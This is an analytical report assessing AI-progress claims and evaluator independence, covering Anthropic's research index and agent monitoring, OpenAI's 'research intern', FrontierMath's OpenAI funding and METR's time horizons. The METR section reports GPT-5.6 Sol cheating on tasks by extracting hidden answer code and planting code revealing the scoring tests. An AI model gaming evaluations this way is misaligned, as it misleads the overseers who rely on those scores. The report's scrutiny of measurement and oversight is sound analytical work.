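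By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously. When Claude "leads" at level 4, a person still supplies the prompt and supervises, though the word may suggest to readers that Claude sets the direction. Press reports blurred the levels further. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that AI "collaborated with humans" on more than 90% of the work, without making clear that this total includes the 26%.

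Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and disclosed that its own models made the ratings. A small bias in the rater could change the result considerably. Suppose Claude really led 18% of the work and collaborated on another 72%. If the rating model mistook one in nine collaborative pieces for work that Claude led, the index would show Claude leading 26%. Such mistakes are plausible because written records may leave out small corrections that a person made.

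But the February figure limits how much of the rise this kind of bias can explain. If Claude had collaborated on a third of the work in February, the same bias would have produced a figure of about 4% for work Claude led, even if it led none. Anthropic reported under 1%. Most of the rise is probably real, unless Claude did very little collaborative work in February or Anthropic changed the rater or the kind of records it used.

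The rise also looks steeper than the underlying change because the index counts only work above a fixed level. If work were spread along the scale in a bell curve instead of falling only at whole numbers, a curve centred on about 3.7, with a standard deviation of about half a level, would match both August figures, with 26% of the work above level 4 and 90% above level 3. A curve of the same width would have to be centred on about 2.8 to leave 1% above level 4 in February, so the average would have risen by a little less than one level in six months.

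That would still be a large change, since a single level separates close direction from supervision. If the average kept rising at the same pace for another six months, the index would jump from 26% to between 80% and 90%. This estimate assumes a bell curve, but any index of this type can jump when many tasks cross the threshold together, so officials shouldn't treat a jump as proof that progress is accelerating.

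To check the index, an outsider would need a random sample of the records, the instructions Anthropic gave the rating model, and the rule for combining ratings into a percentage. The rule matters because counting tasks, working hours or computing power could produce three quite different percentages. People who know the work, and preferably a model from another company, could then rate the sample without seeing Anthropic's ratings. If the two sets of ratings matched, the percentage would deserve much more trust. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measure from inside the company, which could give them what they need.

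The same post contains figures on how Anthropic supervises its AI agents. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Outsiders can't tell from the rate alone whether it is low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed things. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but only about 50 a week reached a person.

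Anthropic also reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during one week in July. When work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, which lowers the figure. But a single week that the company selected is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI bases its claim to have built a research intern on records of how its staff use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

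These figures measure how much OpenAI uses agents, not how much research the agents get done. An agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but noted that its computing power had grown too, which could explain part of the increase.

The most relevant evidence is how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge this, and estimated the difficulty of each task by how long it would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But the published rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and there could be many of these. If the classifier could judge only 60 of 100 tasks and counted 48 successes, the published rate would be 80%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. Researchers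 may also have become better at choosing tasks that suit the agents, which would raise the rate even if the agents hadn't improved.

More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, since real interns need help too. But four to eight hours is at most one working day, whereas OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's post doesn't specify how often a system must succeed, or with how little help, to count as an intern. An outsider with all the records could therefore recalculate the success rates but would have no threshold to compare them with.

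Some of the evidence would be hard to produce by accident. Attendance fell at office hours where teams helped colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where those posts had gone instead. Researchers who had stopped asking colleagues for help were probably getting it from agents. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output, which fits the more modest part of OpenAI's claim, that people still set the research priorities.

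In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, but OpenAI said in its own summary that success rates rose. Without the records, outsiders can't tell how much of any rise comes from better agents and how much from the choice of tasks.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) came closer to testing what an automated researcher would have to do. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A rerun of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

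Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly. The result is also compatible with OpenAI's claim that its intern handles well-defined tasks, because these questions were open-ended. It is more relevant to the 2028 target, because an automated researcher would have to judge what counts as a good answer. The agents fell short at this even though they could do the engineering.

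### How much faster progress has become

AI could do a large share of a company's work without speeding up its progress much. Anthropic also publishes estimates of the speed-up, which have been more cautious than Amodei's "drastically faster". In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of progress. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card was 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

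METR published an outside estimate in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This was higher than the Haiku card's estimate because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A company can therefore substantially change its reported speed-up by choosing which models to count, even if it reports every score accurately.

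METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and concluded that the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An official who worried only that companies exaggerate for investors would have adjusted Anthropic's figure in the wrong direction.

METR's estimate is only partly independent. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic also supplied the data and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR warned that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

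METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A speed-up is the new pace divided by the old one, so a slow starting period inflates it. Analysts with the same recent data could therefore disagree in good faith, depending on the starting pace they use. If scores used to rise 10 points a year and now rise 19, the speed-up is 1.9 times. If 13 points would have been a more normal starting pace, the speed-up is only about 1.5 times.

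Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reported that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them. Anthropic's February risk report had also relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its finding about capability, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such impressions can be unreliable, as in METR's earlier study, where programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

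Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate for the work people had in mind, the whole company would speed up by much less. Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f / 12)

If *f*, the share of the work that AI speeds up, is 55%, the overall speedup is about 2-fold, because the other 45% takes as long as before and soon accounts for most of the remaining time. Even if AI sped up 90% of the work 12-fold, the overall speedup would be less than 6-fold. OpenAI also says that the least automatable tasks will become the important bottlenecks, and it doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with its usage figures.

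### When a company audits a public benchmark

Companies sometimes improve measurements that others also rely on. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create in 2024. It examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

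The faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If every faulty test rejected a correct answer, a model that solved all the sound problems would score about 84%. To score much higher, a model would have to happen to meet the faulty tests' requirements or remember the accepted answers from training. A rise from 80% to 90% on this benchmark could therefore be weak evidence that a model had become better at programming.

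Outsiders could have done much of this audit. The problems, the tests and the accepted solutions are public, so any competent programmer can take a problem that OpenAI called faulty and check whether the test rejects a valid answer. This work requires time and money more than special access. OpenAI's finding about training is harder to confirm, because companies don't publish their training data. Outsiders can only look for signs, such as a model reproducing details of a fix that it could not have worked out from the problem. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, about six months after the audit.

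OpenAI also had something to gain, because a company benefits when a benchmark on which its rivals score well falls out of use. That could influence which benchmarks it audits first. But anyone can check the faulty tests, so OpenAI's motives matter much less here than they do for its research intern. In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Part of that benchmark is public too, so outsiders could repeat some of the work.

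How OpenAI chose problems for the first audit deserves more attention than its motive. It looked at problems that models often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones, because models would usually pass those. The audit was therefore better suited to finding errors that lower a model's score than errors that raise it. An independent auditor who wanted to know how good the models are would also check a random sample of the problems they solved.

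## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by OpenAI

Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, secret so that companies can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't audit the benchmark as they can SWE-bench Verified, and anyone reading a FrontierMath score has to trust whoever holds the problems. For about ten weeks after Epoch introduced the benchmark, the public did not know that OpenAI also had the problems.

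### How the funding came to light

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. For each problem, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and there is no partial credit. The best models at the time solved no more than 2% of the problems. Epoch's paper did not acknowledge any support from OpenAI.

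On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch issued a new version of its paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The footnote did not mention money, or that OpenAI could see the problems.

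In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch revealed the funding in a post on LessWrong, an online forum. According to the post, the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems confidential, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch should have "pushed harder" for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians.

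The contract, which Besiroglu blamed for Epoch's silence, explains only part of it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November launch but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling its contributors that an AI company was paying for the benchmark, but Epoch told only some of them.

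### What the contract allowed

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It also has the solutions, except those to a holdout set of 50 problems, for which Epoch agreed to send only the questions. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published the terms, so the set was unfinished when OpenAI announced its score for o3.

Access to the solutions could raise a model's score in two ways. OpenAI could train the model on them. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised not to do this, but the promise was verbal and outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept it. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could use them to compare experimental versions of a model and keep whichever scored best. After many rounds, the chosen version would probably do better on FrontierMath than on other mathematics of the same difficulty. OpenAI staff said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath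 data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, which would rule out both.

Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or solutions with anyone else. Other developers therefore can't test their models on FrontierMath in-house whenever they like, as OpenAI can. Outside mathematicians can't freely review the problems for mistakes either.

Epoch may also test any model on FrontierMath and publish the result, so OpenAI can't use the contract to suppress a bad score.

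### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of claims that human-level AI is near, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", as Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. He wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when the article appeared.

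Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. He promised that Epoch would test o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen, and that the test would be "airtight", according to Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal.

According to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, the released version of o3 scored about 10% in results Epoch published on 18 April 2025. The test was not airtight, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 private problems Epoch used. Epoch also tested a different model from the one OpenAI had shown in December.

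The gap could have at least three causes other than OpenAI inflating its score. Epoch AI, which was not involved in OpenAI's test, suggests in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a stronger scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. OpenAI had also used an older set of 180 problems.

If the newer set kept the older problems, as seems likely, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Epoch has made ten problems public and leaves them out of its private set. Even if o3 had solved all ten and failed every problem that Epoch added, it would still have scored 35 out of 290, or 12%. So either something else changed too, or the remaining difference of two points is chance.

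Computing power probably explains much of the rest. Glazer pointed out that the December announcement included two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. He did not know what produced the higher score, but thought it might reflect extreme amounts of computing or a majority vote over many attempts. He was fairly sure the public could not get such performance from the model. The lower score matched what Epoch later found, according to a report carried by BusinessGhana.

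The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised it for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology. ARC Prize found that the public version did significantly worse than the December version on the foundation's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI had no special access to ARC Prize's secret problems, so this drop is evidence that the released model was really weaker.

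None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath or made up a number. Marcus's criticism of how the result was presented was stronger. An official who heard "25%" in December probably took it as the ability of a product about to be released, when it was the score of an unreleased model run at unknown expense. Epoch's test of the released model could neither confirm nor refute that figure.

Companies' scores are not always this hard to reproduce. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with the scores companies reported for their leading models, and found no significant differences. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% according to Epoch. This is some reassurance about how companies run tests, but not about how they train their models, because GPQA's questions are public and a model that had memorised them would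 do equally well whoever ran the test.

### What the held-out problems can detect

Like SecureBio, Epoch can check whether a model does better on the shared problems than on the held-out ones, and it has published this comparison for several of OpenAI's models. The comparison covers Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate difficulty, and Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that Epoch added in 2025. OpenAI has all 290 private questions in Tiers 1–3 but only 237 of the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In Tier 4, OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20.

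| Model | Tier | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

The GPT-5 Pro row comes from the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro. That conclusion is fair, because if OpenAI had trained its models on the Tier 4 solutions, they would be unlikely to do twice as badly on those problems as on ones they had never seen.

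But the comparison would miss a moderate advantage. Only 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 have held-out solutions. For a model that solves about half the problems, the standard error of the gap between the two groups is nearly 8 points, so the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that OpenAI's access added 10 points to the score on the other 237 problems. Tier 4 has even fewer problems, so the gap there would have to be nearly 30 points.

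The Tier 4 results also suggest that the held-out problems are easier for AI models, which could hide an advantage. A fairer check would compare OpenAI's model with a rival's on both groups of problems. If a Google model solved 5% of the problems OpenAI has and 50% of the held-out ones, GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% and 50% would look suspicious, even though it did worse on the problems OpenAI has.

A holdout set of any size would fail to detect some kinds of advantage. OpenAI could hire mathematicians to solve the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, because it has the questions. It could also train on thousands of new problems in the same style, which would raise its scores on both the held-out problems and the rest. Every test also exposes the questions a little. Epoch ran DeepSeek's model on another company's servers for data security, but it tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the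 questions passed through OpenAI's systems. Readers have to assume that OpenAI doesn't collect them.

A holdout set also can't show how a model reached its answer. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch allows models to search the web, so this was legitimate, and finding the right paper is a useful skill. But an official might take the solution as evidence of original mathematics. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* similarly argues that people who can't see the problems can't tell whether a higher score reflects deeper reasoning or just problems that were simpler than expected.

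### Errors in 42% of the problems

In 2026, Epoch found errors in the benchmark that were unrelated to OpenAI's access. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch announced on 11 May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a higher final count, with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

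Errors like these usually lower scores, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. After the correction, scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed much the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). So the uncorrected benchmark ranked models fairly well but was a poor measure of how good they were. If an official compares a score from before June with a later one, some of the apparent progress will be due to the correction.

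Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find. The rules that stop companies from training on the problems also stop thousands of other people from checking them for mistakes, whereas programmers could check SWE-bench Verified. Epoch would have faced this difficulty with any funder, but needing OpenAI's written permission made outside review even harder. Epoch also lists OpenAI as a client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, so OpenAI may have paid for some of the checking. It had a reason to want the errors fixed, since its models would score higher, but so did every other developer.

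In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model "saturates" Tier 4 with a score of 98%. Vellum, an AI software company, published a table that credits OpenAI's announcement and gives a more exact score of 97.6%. OpenAI published the score, but it is less clear who ran the test.

The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and a score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private ones. So the test seems to have covered every private problem. Before the correction, OpenAI did not have 20 of the private problems. The correction removed seven problems from the whole tier, so at least 13 of those 20 should remain. Unless the terms have changed, OpenAI could not have tested Astra on them by itself. Either Epoch ran at least that part of the test, or it gave OpenAI the missing problems or some way to use them.

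Astra also failed only one problem, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 13 held-out problems. If they were still secret, memorised solutions can't explain this result. This makes Astra's score much more convincing than o3's, even though the same company announced both. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also lists Astra as the leader on mathematical benchmarks. The score doesn't show how much computing power Astra used, and Tier 4 can no longer measure whether later models are improving, because almost all of its problems have been solved.

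### What Epoch changed

After the affair, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish agreements covering either. It has largely done so. When it posts about OpenAI's models, Epoch states which problems OpenAI can see and gives separate scores for the rest, so readers can judge the effect of access. If Epoch had done this in December 2024, the o3 score would have been much less misleading.

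xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4. Connection failures had affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted such problems as wrong. This score and the 10% for o3 are the best evidence for Epoch's independence, because in both cases it published a number that its paying client would not have liked.

For a newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch uses problems that mathematicians have not yet solved, so no sponsor can hold the answers. This design protects a score better than a promise not to train on the answers. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, and promises to grant that access uniformly and non-exclusively, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. OpenAI was a client for this work in 2026 but has no special right to the verifiers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved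 none of the problems.

Epoch still discloses only part of its finances. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the amounts of almost every large donation, including those from its main philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, but not what companies pay Epoch for its work. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI supplies 2% of Epoch's income or more than the 10% or 15% that other professions treat as a threat to independence. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, so it gains a little when investors become more confident about AI. It discloses these investments but not their size.

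## METR's time horizons

The *International AI Safety Report* and the OECD rely on METR's time horizons to judge how fast AI agents are improving. METR, unlike Epoch, says it has never accepted money from an AI company. But it depends on the companies for early access to models, free computing and confidential information. How much this affects a time horizon depends on which steps of the measurement need the companies' help.

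### How METR produces the number

METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. Some take a person a few minutes, and others, such as building an expert AI player for a new board game, take about a day. In January 2026, METR expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). METR chooses the tasks itself and keeps some private.

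METR then estimates how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. That would inflate the AI's time horizon. Excluding people who failed probably has the opposite effect, since many of them would have needed longer.

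The companies can first affect the results when a model attempts the tasks. METR tries the model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold, then runs it six times on each task in a larger set. It can test a released model with the same access as any customer, but only the company can provide a model before release. A company can also suggest how to get the best performance from its model, but this doesn't always help. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, did much worse with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with METR's.

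METR next looks for cheating, such as a model finding the hidden answer instead of doing the work. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. METR itself decides which runs count as cheating, but the companies sometimes provide the model's private reasoning, which can make cheating easier to spot.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts how often the model succeeds at tasks of each length. In simplified form, the curve is:

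p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which *p* is one half, and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes, which makes *k* about 0.8. The curve predicts that the model succeeds at about 90% of ten-minute tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks.

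The curve is so shallow that small differences in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot. If a change in scoring doubled this model's odds of success at every task length, raising its success rate at 2 hours 42 minutes from 50% to 67%, its 50% horizon would more than double.

METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, so anyone can refit the curve. Repeating the whole measurement would also require the private tasks.

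### The long tasks

METR's choice of tasks affects both the horizons and the trend. When METR moved to the larger collection, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, although the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR said the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it called a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

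No company was involved in that change. Faster progress fits what many of METR's donors already believe, but METR published the old and new values side by side, so readers can see how much the tasks contributed. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%.

METR's measurements are less reliable for the newest models because few of its tasks are long enough to challenge them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the other 26. In January, it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. In May, it put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and by then it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

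When a model solves most of the long tasks, its horizon depends heavily on the few it fails, and some of those may be faulty. METR found seven problematic tasks among the ones an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed, and leaving them out raised the model's horizon by 28%. METR considered this procedure biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

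In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. METR (2026) reported three time horizons for the model, depending on how it scored the cheating attempts.

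| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress.

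None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting every attempt that involves cheating as a failure could understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes would credit the model with work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

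METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So OpenAI's cooperation mattered most after METR's own test had stopped giving a clear answer. Relying on the trend doesn't fully solve this problem, because such a test should detect a model that has broken away from the trend.

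OpenAI did not choose among the three scoring methods, and METR could have produced the same kind of estimate by testing the public model after release. But OpenAI gave METR early access to the model, its raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Without the raw reasoning, METR might have missed some of the cheating and reported a higher horizon.

### Money and staff

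METR relies mainly on donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million received in all of 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, since donors may pay their commitments over several years, but METR clearly has much more money than it did.

METR names many of its donors but does not say how much most of them gave. They include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which is based at TED, the conference organisation. According to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR would receive about $17 million of a $38 million programme shared with RAND. Several other donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily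 on reducing AI risk, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*.

The UK AI Security Institute, which supplies most of the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, is also a donor to METR. The tie is weak, since any such report would probably include METR's figures, but a British official who compares the report with METR's own publications is comparing two sources that the same institute supported.

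METR could still afford to measure time horizons without free tokens (the units of text that companies charge for). It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt. With 170 tasks and six attempts at each, that is at most about 33 billion tokens. Even at an illustrative price of $10 per million, they would cost about $330,000, less than half a percent of the new commitments. Losing the free tokens would cost METR more than this, because it also uses them for other research.

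METR takes no fees for its risk assessments either, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Apollo Research, another evaluator, instead argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, as in longer-established industries. Refusing fees removes the fear of losing a paying client, but it leaves METR reliant on donors and does not remove the fear of losing access.

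METR has also become stricter about donations from individuals. In an earlier appeal, it was open to gifts from people who worked at AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a leading AI company.

The personal ties are harder to remove. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, worked at DeepMind and then spent three years at OpenAI. TIME reported that she left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests of AI. She described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so her history there could as easily make her harsh as lenient. Xataka reported that Joe Benton had recently joined METR from Anthropic, and that Josh Engels had come from DeepMind. People also move the other way.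 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, had at least one author who had moved to Anthropic by the time it was published.

METR has told donors that it competes with AI companies for researchers and that the companies' rising salaries make hiring difficult. Barnes said in 2026 that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The companies METR assesses are therefore attractive alternative employers for its researchers. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years may not want to write a hostile report about it now.

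METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. Readers depend on METR to decide which ones remain. Its handling of confidential information may also limit how closely colleagues can check each other's work. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code name (METR, 2026). Companies would be unlikely to share the models otherwise, but researchers outside the group can't easily question judgements made within it.

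### What companies have been able to block

METR had very little power in its earliest tests for OpenAI and Anthropic. It worked under non-disclosure agreements with no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. It could not test the final version of GPT-4 or train the model further, which might have revealed more of its abilities. METR called these projects informal pilots or research collaborations, and in 2024 it stated publicly that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude.

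Later reports gave outsiders more information, but companies still had a say in what they contained. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. For the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, so the restriction affected its statements about risk more than a time horizon for a released model.

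METR obtained better terms for a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which appeared in May, but they could redact their own non-public information. Any company could also withdraw without public notice before approving what METR was allowed to disclose, so readers cannot tell whether others joined and dropped out.

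METR disclosed how its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the report. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions. That is reasonable, but METR does not say that it applied the same standard to flattering claims. Officials should therefore expect the report to be somewhat kinder to the companies than the evidence alone would justify, although METR stands by its conclusions.

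Although no one else edits its text, METR relies on information it can't always check. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that no one had deliberately suppressed the model's relevant abilities, and that OpenAI had shared any tools or techniques known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR listed these assurances in its report and said it had assumed they were true without verifying them. Officials can therefore see which parts of the conclusion would fail if those assurances were wrong.

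### The trial that found AI slowed programmers down

METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers is the best evidence on whether METR's ties lead it to exaggerate AI's abilities. METR (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI tools on each task, which made it unlikely that they had kept AI for the harder ones.

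The work took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by about 20%. The result suited neither the companies nor the many donors who think AI may soon become very powerful, so it is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings.

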